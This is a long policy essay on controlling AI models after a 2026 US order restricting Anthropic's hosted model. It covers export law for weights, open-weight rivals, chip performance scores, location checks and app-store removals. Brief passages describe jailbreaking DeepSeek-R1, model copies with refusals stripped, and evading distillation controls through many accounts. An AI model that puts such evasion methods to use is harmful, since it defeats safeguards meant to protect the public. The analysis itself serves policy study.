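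The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic itself might have a plausible claim to the exclusion. That seems doubtful for the weights, because Anthropic kept them secret and published the model's answers to people's questions.

A developer's licence can affect whether a model counts as published. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 easily counts because its MIT licence lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute it. Meta's Llama licence has more conditions, and lawyers might disagree about whether they restrict further distribution.

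The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried once to put model weights on the export control list, through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule aimed to control the spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. Its entry for weights, numbered 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that SB 53 later used. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning counted towards the total and that the entry exempted any model whose weights met the definition of "published". Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* likewise describes the entry as a control on closed-weight models. The rule therefore did not restrict open weights.

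The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown more cautiously describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, BIS had no working list entry for weights when it wrote to Anthropic a year later. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, suggested in August 2025 that the US opposed export controls on open models.

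The 2025 rule wouldn't have had the same effect as the June order, because it controlled copies of the weights. It might have stopped Anthropic from sending Fable 5 to a data centre abroad, but the programmer in Toronto could have kept asking it questions.

| What a person in Toronto obtains | Is it an export under US rules? | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers | Disputed | Anthropic can cut off access within hours |
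| A copy of Fable 5's secret weights | Yes, if someone sends it from the US | A licence requirement can block a lawful transfer |
| Weights that an American company has already published | Generally outside the rules | The company can close its download page, but other copies remain |
| Weights that a Chinese company has published | Generally outside the rules | The publisher has little reason to respond |
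| Answers from a model on the person's own laptop | No, since nobody sends them | Nothing |

The government's legal claim over hosted answers was doubtful, but the order was easy to enforce because Anthropic is an American company that could shut off access to the models itself. Export law fits model weights much better until they are published. After that, the exclusion for published material applies, and the developer can no longer withdraw every copy.

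### What it takes to run GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, anywhere. The US government couldn't have issued a comparable order against GLM-5.2, because the developer is Chinese, the weights are public, and there is no single server to switch off.

A business might own the kind of server that large open-weight models like GLM-5.2 need, but a gaming computer is not enough. GLM-4.5, an earlier Z.ai model from 2025, has 355 billion parameters, which take up about 178 GB even at 4 bits each. That is more than five times the memory of an RTX 5090 and well beyond a laptop with 128 GB, and GLM-5.2 is unlikely to need less. Someone with several expensive workstations might be able to run it, but most users will send their requests to a hosting company.

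GLM-5.2's release shows that a model can be outside its developer's control, and beyond the reach of an American export order, while still running in a data centre. It doesn't show that a frontier model now runs on people's phones. A bank in São Paulo could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and neither Z.ai nor the US government could turn it off, though Brazilian authorities could still find the bank.

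GLM-5.2 also wasn't a full replacement for what Anthropic had withdrawn. In AISI's tests, its hacking ability was four to seven months behind that of closed models. A foreign security team that lost Mythos 5 on Friday could have downloaded GLM-5.2 on Saturday and used it for a great deal of ordinary work, but it wouldn't have recovered the same ability.

### Where export controls could still apply

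Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The June case and the published-technology exclusion suggest where those chokepoints might be and how much controls at each might achieve.

An American developer that plans to post its model's weights holds the only copies until it does so. BIS could send it an "is informed" letter before then, and the developer could physically comply. It is less clear whether it would legally have to. The developer could argue that posting the weights makes them published, so it never exports anything the rules cover. BIS could answer that the weights are controlled until they are posted. Once they are posted, the dispute would no longer matter in practice, because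 strangers would have copies.

Distillation helps open models catch up with closed ones, but it requires a great many requests to the closed model's endpoint. Hosted providers can look for those requests and cut off the accounts behind them. A narrow control on bulk access by named foreign laboratories would be easier to justify than a general ban on foreigners, and easier for providers to carry out. It wouldn't undo what existing models have already gained from distillation, and determined laboratories could get around it by spreading their requests over many accounts or using resellers.

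If a large open model needs a data centre, a government can try to control who rents the machines. The Remote Access Security Act could help if it became law, because it would extend export rules to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Controlling rentals doesn't affect a model small enough to run on a gaming card. For those models, the remaining physical control is over chip sales.

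Regulation could also target American companies that offer Chinese models, though that would be a matter of imports rather than exports. By September 2026 the debate in Washington had come to include making companies liable for hosting those models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned against broad restrictions, according to an article in Lawfare.

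Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign threats to American information technology, might suit that purpose better than export law. The Harvard essay calls it a poor basis for the Fable order because it was designed for imports, but a Chinese model on an American server is much closer to an import. However, the emergency-powers statute behind the executive order bars controls on "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether a file of weights qualifies.

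Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects both a ban on open models and an exemption for them, arguing that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. This fits the case for testing before release, but such a rule gives the US government leverage mainly over American developers. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. A safety test that most models passed would have a smaller effect than a shutdown, but a Chinese developer could still publish a model that an American one had to hold back.

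### Whether weights are speech

Any American law that required a licence to publish weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the government had used export rules to stop a law professor from posting encryption programs. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

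Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks weights differ from source code. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights function mainly as instructions to a machine, and people don't read them to learn ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

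An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression, made from expression, so there is a case for treating them as pure speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to tailor the restriction narrowly. The essay doesn't rule out regulating AI. Preventing a catastrophic cyberattack would surely be a compelling reason, but a rule covering every large model would be hard to call narrow.

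A third position focuses on the model's outputs. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, when ChatGPT names its favourite Beatle, no human is communicating that opinion, so it makes little sense to treat the answer as the developer's speech. The article accepts that some laws about weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional. A law that allowed only models with approved political views would be a clear example.

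Rozenshtein is more persuasive about what weights mostly do, but researchers also study weights, alter them and publish the resulting files to make a point about how models work. A licensing law would cover those files too, so a file's purpose may end up mattering more than its type.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof there. An official who wanted to block a model's release might similarly have to state the danger, meet a deadline and persuade a judge.

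The June letter had none of these features. Anthropic received it without a detailed explanation, and neither the company nor its customers knew what would end the restriction. The damage was at least reversible, because Fable was a hosted model and Anthropic could turn it back on. A delay in publishing weights is also reversible, but a mistaken decision to allow publication is permanent. This is a reason to let officials briefly pause the publication of weights, subject to prompt court review.

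### Whether denial sends users to open models

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that American AI could become unavailable overnight, and that the sensible response was to find models nobody could withdraw. They point to GLM-5.2's release the next day and to an open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later. In Japan, Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing of all three was no coincidence.

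The order can explain the advertising more easily than the models themselves. A model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had it nearly ready when the order was issued. Z.ai may have brought the release forward in response, or it may only have seen a good opportunity to mention borders in its advertising.

Their figures on use are more substantial. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have come before 12 June, and price is an obvious alternative explanation, given how little DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost in AISI's network test. OpenRouter's traffic also goes to hosted models, so customers who switched still send their requests through servers whose owners can keep logs and obey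 orders.

The claim is more persuasive about large organisations that plan years ahead. A hospital in Lyon that had built its records system around Fable would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening because of a dispute it had no part in. It would then have good reason to keep an open-weight model on its own servers, if only as a reserve. The hospital would want a dependable supply rather than an escape from a safety rule, so this isn't regulatory arbitrage in Partnoy's sense. But once the hospital switched to its own model, Fable's provider could no longer monitor its use.

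In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the government's reversal shows it couldn't sustain the restriction while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. Cody probably overstates how comparable they were. Anthropic had also offered concessions, and Rozenshtein had noted that a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American industry.

If foreign users respond as Graylin and Rosenwasser expect, each use of the switch will make the next one less effective, because fewer of the people it is meant to stop will still depend on an American server. A government might accept that loss of effectiveness in an emergency, for instance if attackers were using a hosted model against hospitals and the provider couldn't stop them. It would be hard to justify for a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, revealed nothing other models couldn't find.

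## Export limits on gaming graphics cards and proposals for controls in the chip

A hospital or bank that stops relying on American servers still needs chips to run its own model, as does anyone running a model at home. Export law suits chips better than model weights, which people can download. The US already limits which chips companies may sell to China and some other countries, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Unlike endpoint duties, which cover what people do with a model, both measures regulate where chips go.

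### How the rules score a chip

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, scores chips by their "total processing performance". The formula is in entry 3A090 of its control list, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

score = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers

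A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of the computation in running a language model. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each one as two operations. The score is therefore the data sheet's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

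Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, but this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The rule counts only performance without sparsity, which is half as much, or 1,676 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives a score of 6,704.

The table applies the same method to Nvidia's published specifications. The 5090 D and 5090 D V2 are reduced versions for China, and the DGX Spark is a small desktop computer. The H200 is a data-centre chip included for comparison, and its score comes from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

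| | Trillion operations a second, without sparsity | Bits | Score | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |
| DGX Spark | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s |
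| H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |

### How the rules treat gaming cards

The RTX 4090 and 5090 are both over the threshold, and the 5090 D is 50 points under it, almost certainly by design. Nvidia had already made a 4090 D for China, which scores about 4,700, after a rule in the Federal Register (2023) gave the entry roughly its present form.

BIS also controls chips that score 1,600 or more if they reach a cut-off of 5.92 points per square millimetre. The 5090 D's chip measures 750 square millimetres, which gives it 6.3 points per square millimetre, above the cut-off. It is exempt because a note excludes products that score below 4,800 and that their makers don't design or market for data centres. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, it would need a licence to send it to China.

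Gaming cards that score 4,800 or more stay on the list but qualify for two exceptions. Under an April 2024 rule in the Federal Register, a seller can ship them to countries such as Saudi Arabia without notifying BIS. For China, the seller must notify BIS first, and BIS can then require a licence. Neither exception covers shipments to Russia or Iran.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on exporting more powerful chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200 and the RTX 5090 both meet these limits. But an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter may send China no more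 than half as many units as it sells in the US. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so it wouldn't apply to a card shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a shop in Shanghai.

Congress may soon tighten the rules again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell product but far weaker than the data-centre chips legislators have in mind, so whether the ban would cover it depends on the final definitions.

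### Why the score fits local inference poorly

To write each token, a computer has to read every weight it is using from memory and do about two operations with it. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has roughly 17 GB of weights. The RTX 5090 can read that much about 104 times a second, so it can write at most about 104 tokens a second for one user. Its arithmetic units, working on 16-bit numbers, could process about 6,500 tokens a second. Memory speed therefore sets the limit, and most of the arithmetic speed that BIS measures goes unused.

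The 5090 D has the same memory as the full card, so its maximum speed is also 104 tokens a second, even though its score is 29 per cent lower. The two cards are nearly equivalent for running a chatbot at home, which makes the 5090 D a clearer case of regulatory arbitrage than most local AI.

In August 2025 Nvidia released the V2, which has less and slower memory but the same score, because the score doesn't reflect memory. It can generate at most about 78 tokens a second. More importantly for a local user, the 32-billion-parameter model no longer fits, because it needs 24.7 GiB with its cache and overheads and the V2 has only 22.4 GiB.

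Arithmetic speed matters for reading a long prompt or generating images. It also matters when a server answers many people at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads for several users. The score therefore suits data centres, which BIS mainly wanted to control.

The DGX Spark shows how misleading the score can be elsewhere. Its processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, a design called unified memory that Apple's computers also use. The Spark scores less than a third as much as the RTX 5090 but has four times the memory. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, or about 63 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on the Spark but not on the gaming card. The Spark's slow memory limits it to at most about 16 tokens a second with the 32-billion-parameter model. But gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, which raises the ceiling to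 nearly 100. Real speeds are lower but still quite usable.

The Spark has the lowest score in the table but can run a much larger model than any of the gaming cards, and the consumer note exempts it as long as Nvidia markets it for desktop use and not for data centres. The January rule makes exporters report the memory packaged with a chip but sets no maximum. BIS could add one, but a maximum low enough to cover the Spark would also cover many computers that people buy to edit video, and it would not restrict two older gaming cards installed in one computer.

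### Controlling buyers and controlling use

Even a perfect score would determine only who may buy a chip. The thief who wants the fraudulent bank email can buy an RTX 5090 in a shop in Leeds, while a law-abiding gamer in Shanghai can buy only the reduced card. The export check happens once, before anyone knows what the card will run, whereas a provider with an endpoint can check every request and cut off the thief without affecting anyone in Shanghai.

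One condition in the January rule resembles an endpoint duty. A Chinese data centre that buys the chips must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using them remotely, including for inference. The exporter must also list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS can ask for this because a data centre has an operator who knows the customers, whereas a gaming card has no operator other than its owner.

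To replace the endpoint, then, the control would have to be in the chip and keep working after the sale.

### Location checks

Congress's main proposal of this kind is the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips to show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose inspections, statements from the companies involved, or electronic location checks.

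To check a chip's location electronically, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. If a chip that should be in Singapore were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds.

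The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, apparently had fewer doubts in private. Representative Bill Foster recalled its staff's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. On 30 November it announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

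Faisal reports that the bill wasn't law as of 4 December but had cleared its last major obstacle when Senator Tim Scott agreed to let it be added to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a one-year deadline from the House committee's text, while PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, gives 180 days. Rehman also objects that the House text allows inspections to be only periodic, so a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming could move the evidence first.

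The act's definitions determine whether it would cover gaming cards. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) applied to chips under entry 3A090. Under that wording, an exported RTX 5090 would need a location check, but the 5090 D and the DGX Spark would not. The act would also not cover any card sold within the US.

Location checks suit large shipments of data-centre chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. BIS has good reason to send an inspector if a thousand such chips in a Singapore data centre stop responding to the checks, but a single gaming computer may stop responding because its owner has gone on holiday or unplugged the router. Even when a card responds every time, the checks can't show whether it is running a game or writing phishing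 emails.

The Senate version comes closer to regulating use. It would have the Commerce Department study additional measures, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing), and would let the department require them later.

### Licences that expire and checks that work offline

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the fullest case for moving safeguards into hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights mostly pushes their users to places with less oversight, and that poorer countries need open-weight models because they can't train their own. He would let the weights circulate and put the controls in the chips that run them.

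One of his proposals is an operating licence that a chip can check without a network connection. The licensing authority would sign a small file containing the chip's identity and an expiry date. The chip would verify the signature with a key stored inside it and compare the expiry date with its own clock. Before the licence ran out, the owner would get a new one online or on a physical device such as a memory stick. If the owner didn't renew it, the chip would slow down or shut off.

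The clock has to resist tampering, or the owner could keep setting it back. Gomes cites a research system called Keyfort that adds secure timekeeping to enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. Keyfort also protects against restoring an enclave to an earlier state. Its published timings for moving an enclave between devices cover enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of data, about a millionth of the size of a 32-billion-parameter model.

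Another proposal is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running or the work it has done. A chip without a connection could store these statements in protected memory and provide them later. FlexHEG, a design that Gomes favours, would enforce the rules with a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could report an aggregate conclusion, such as whether a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the data.

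Most existing enclaves run on a computer's main processor. In tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran DeepSeek models on average about 12 times as fast as main processors, and data passed between the two unencrypted. Nvidia offers protected computing on its data-centre chips but not on gaming cards. A home computer therefore can't yet attest to what its graphics card is doing, and FlexHEG remains a proposal.

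Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, frontier models would run only on registered hardware to prevent unauthorised copies, and governed chips would have to check in periodically. He says these rules wouldn't restrict how people deploy models. This is sensible for a first step, but someone could use Qwen3-8B on a laptop to write the bank email in six languages without breaking any of the rules.

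A stricter rule could allow a chip to run only approved models. This would block copies with their refusals removed, but it would also block every other modified copy, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would need approval for the result. An approved model might still write the bank email, and the chip would have to examine prompts to prevent that.

### The backdoor objection

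Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers a chip that checks whether its computations amount to malicious use. He sees the appeal, since it would relieve developers of open-weight models of a monitoring duty they can't perform. But he argues that it would be at least a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for watching everything people compute with AI. He points to Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks partly through wiretap systems required by law.

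Ball also expects such controls to drive users into an underground market and give rival countries another reason to build their own chips. Once those countries have built their own chips, the US loses the control it had.

Gomes replies that no control is invulnerable, and that a control should be judged by whether it makes evasion meaningfully harder than it is now. Door locks don't stop every burglar, but people still fit them. He accepts that governments could misuse the controls and proposes safeguards. Several parties would have to sign any order to slow or disable chips, as with the codes for nuclear weapons. Auditors could see a permanent record of every order, and the rules would lapse unless renewed.

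Ball's main complaint is that the controls give attackers a new way in. The door-lock argument doesn't address this, only the complaint that people will get round the controls. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it doesn't help if an attacker finds a flaw in the part of the chip that carries out the orders. The same flaw would exist in millions of computers.

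The comparison with locks also depends on each burglar having to pick each lock. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. The next month Nvidia published a test driver that accidentally removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on cards with this kind of limit. Once one person has found a bypass in software, everyone else can download it. Gomes's argument is much stronger for tamper-proof enclosures, which might force people to attack each chip physically.

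The strength of the objection depends on what the chip reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, maintains that ping-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable surveillance. That is reasonable for a data centre whose address is already on the export papers. It is more doubtful for a home computer, because the chip's location may also reveal its owner's. Monitoring prompts would be worse for privacy. Ansari notes that checking each query affects users' privacy in a way that checking each training run doesn't. To take over the endpoint's main duties, a chip would have to read what people type, and people would lose the confidentiality that led many of them to run models locally.

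### Cards and computers already sold

Many devices already in use would also lack any new control. Gomes acknowledges that older chips will keep running for years and that FlexHEG would mostly go into new ones, although some older chips might accept partial versions. He compares this to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a long transition. As old chips wear out, chips with the control would make up a larger share of those in use.

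This is plausible for data centres, since their owners replace equipment often to stay competitive. Gaming cards stay in use longer, and people sell them second-hand. If a fifth of the remaining cards went out of use each year, about a third of today's cards would still be in use after five years. Their owners could refuse any update that added a control, or reinstall an older driver.

Old graphics cards become more useful as models improve. The best model that a 128 GB laptop could run improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and an RTX 4090 bought in 2022 will run better models in 2028 than it does today. During a transition to chips with built-in controls, anyone who wanted to avoid them could buy an old card second-hand, so the controls would make evasion only slightly harder until most of the old cards had worn out.

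## Removing an app from stores while the model stays available for download

New chip controls would take years to reach most home computers, but Apple and Google can remove an app from their phone stores in an afternoon. In 2025, regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot app over the personal data it sent to China. The app left the stores in Italy and, for ten weeks, in South Korea, but anyone could still download the weights of its DeepSeek-R1 model throughout.

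### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't entered the Italian market, that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) didn't apply to it, and that it had already removed its app from Italian stores. The Garante disagreed and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data, that the company had no representative in the EU, and that it stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

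The app was no longer in either store by the day of the order, but the Garante noted that the website still worked and that existing users could still log in. The removal had done little more than stop new people from installing the app.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) began with a recommendation, and DeepSeek agreed to halt new downloads from 15 February while the PIPC examined how the app handled data, Asia Business Daily reports. On 24 April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the prompts went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said this helped it improve the service and its security. The PIPC replied that neither purpose required whole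 prompts. DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

If DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations within 10 days, the recommendations would count as an official order and DeepSeek would have to report its progress within 60 days (Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). DeepSeek accepted some of them, published a privacy policy in Korean and returned to the stores on 28 April (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). It presumably wanted to keep its Korean customers, which gave the PIPC leverage that the Garante lacked over a company that denied being in Italy.

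Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its app from the German stores or make its data transfers lawful. It did neither, and on 27 June she tried to get the stores to act by reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Under Article 46 of the GDPR, a company may send personal data to a country the EU hasn't approved only with safeguards that give people enforceable rights, and Kamp found that DeepSeek hadn't shown any. She made the report under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to the platform that hosts it.

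Both companies refused to block the app, according to the annual report of Kamp's office (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Jahresbericht 2025*). She planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' own complaint systems, which Article 20 of the DSA requires, and then perhaps go to an out-of-court settlement body. The public record shows no result since.

A notice under Article 16 doesn't oblige a store to remove an app, but a store that clearly knows it is hosting something illegal and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises the law professor Theodore Christakis's argument that this makes Apple and Google judges of complicated privacy disputes. He also doubts the accusation that DeepSeek illegally transfers data, because under the guidelines of the EU's data protection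 authorities, a company that collects data directly from users isn't "transferring" it, even if the company is in China. Kamp's notice, however, describes DeepSeek passing the data on to other Chinese companies that process it, which may well count as a transfer, though a store's review team can hardly be expected to decide whether it does.

### When running the model at home removes the harm

Suppose a translator in Berlin has been pasting her clients' contracts into DeepSeek's app. After reading about Kamp's notice, she downloads one of the six smaller versions of R1 (1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters) that DeepSeek published in January 2025 and runs it in LM Studio. The GDPR's rules on transfers no longer apply to her prompts, because they stay on her computer.

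She has complied with the rule by a different route. The rule concerned where the contracts went, and nobody in China now receives them, so her clients have the protection it was meant to give them. The move still looks like regulatory arbitrage, because she gets much the same help and the rule no longer applies. A man who loses his nudification app and then runs the same kind of model on his own computer has also escaped a rule, but the colleague in the picture is no better off. The two cases differ in whether the harm the rule was meant to prevent continues after the move.

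The GDPR still requires the translator to protect her clients' data, and she would be responsible if she left an unencrypted laptop on a train. She has also accepted a weaker model, because the full R1 needs several servers. A hosting company in Frankfurt could run the full model for her without sending anything to China, and German regulators could inspect the company.

A regulator worried about what R1 writes would also gain nothing if people moved from the app to a downloaded copy. In January 2025, researchers at the network company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, using an automated method of getting around safeguards, and the model blocked none of them.

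The downloadable weights didn't undermine the three regulators, because most of DeepSeek's customers would never install a model themselves, and those who did avoided the privacy problem. The weights arguably made the regulators' position easier, because people who lost the app could still use a version of the model.

### Nudification apps in the stores

The harm from nudification apps comes from the picture, whether a phone or a server made it. Both stores' rules prohibited these apps before the EU banned them, so the apps are a fair test of store review.

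The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, ran two investigations of nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in 2026. For the first, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, it searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. It tested the apps on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist, asking image and video generators to undress the woman and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. For the second, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, it entered seven search terms from new accounts and tested the top ten results for each.

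| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's store | 47 apps | 18 of the 46 apps that the searches returned |
| Google's store | 55 apps | 20 of 49 |
| Downloads of these apps, both stores | 705 million | 483 million |
| Their revenue to date | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Apple then removed | 28 by its own count, 27 by TTP's | 15 |
| Apps Google then removed | 31 | 7 |

TTP found 64 different apps in January, 38 of which were in both stores. It counted apps that put women in bikinis as well as those that produced nudes, a broader category than the EU's ban covers. It also counted some paid apps based on the templates they displayed, without testing them. The download and revenue figures cover all use of the apps, much of it harmless. The 40 per cent figure from April is a share of the search results for words like "deepnude", not of photo apps in general.

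Even so, the April findings are hard to excuse. Apple had sold ads for nudification apps, and these ads were the first result in three searches. When TTP began typing "AI NSFW", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Thirty-one of the apps had ratings that let minors use them. Apple declined to comment. Google said it had suspended many of the apps and that it investigates reported violations.

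Outside pressure changed some apps. TTP retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had all made nudes for its January report, and found that none would still do so, though all three still produced bikini images. One developer in Tokyo said he hadn't known that Grok, the model behind his app, could produce such images, and he tightened the settings. Replies like his suggest that many developers had never checked. They also show that at least some of the apps ran their models on servers, where the model's provider could have intervened too. If the model runs on the phone, the store and the app's developer are the only companies that can intervene.

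Daffalla, Chao and Zeng's *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is among ordinary photo apps. The researchers collected 420 apps by searching for the harmless term "face swap" and found 155 that let users combine any two pictures. They tested each with four pairs of AI-generated images, varying sex and skin tone because nudity detectors can perform differently across them. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, 109 apps allowed the nude swaps and another 16 blocked only some. The share without safeguards was 80 per cent in Apple's store and 59 per cent in Google's.

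None of the 155 apps' listings described a nudification tool, so a reviewer who read only the listings would miss that use. The test that exposed the apps took four swaps each, and three academics ran it on all 155, so Apple and Google could run it too.

On 16 July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told Apple to remove eight nudify apps and Google to remove five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple soon took down several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). American courts have often treated app stores as distributors that aren't liable for what developers upload. Chiu hopes to avoid that defence by focusing on the cut the stores take from each payment (Malwarebytes, *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits*).

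### What a reviewer can test

Google's rules ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Apple long relied on broader bans on offensive and pornographic material, but in October 2026 it explicitly banned nudification apps, including those disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), who campaigns on the issue, points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's earlier rules already excluded these apps. Sherman is right that the new wording matters less than whether anyone tests the apps.

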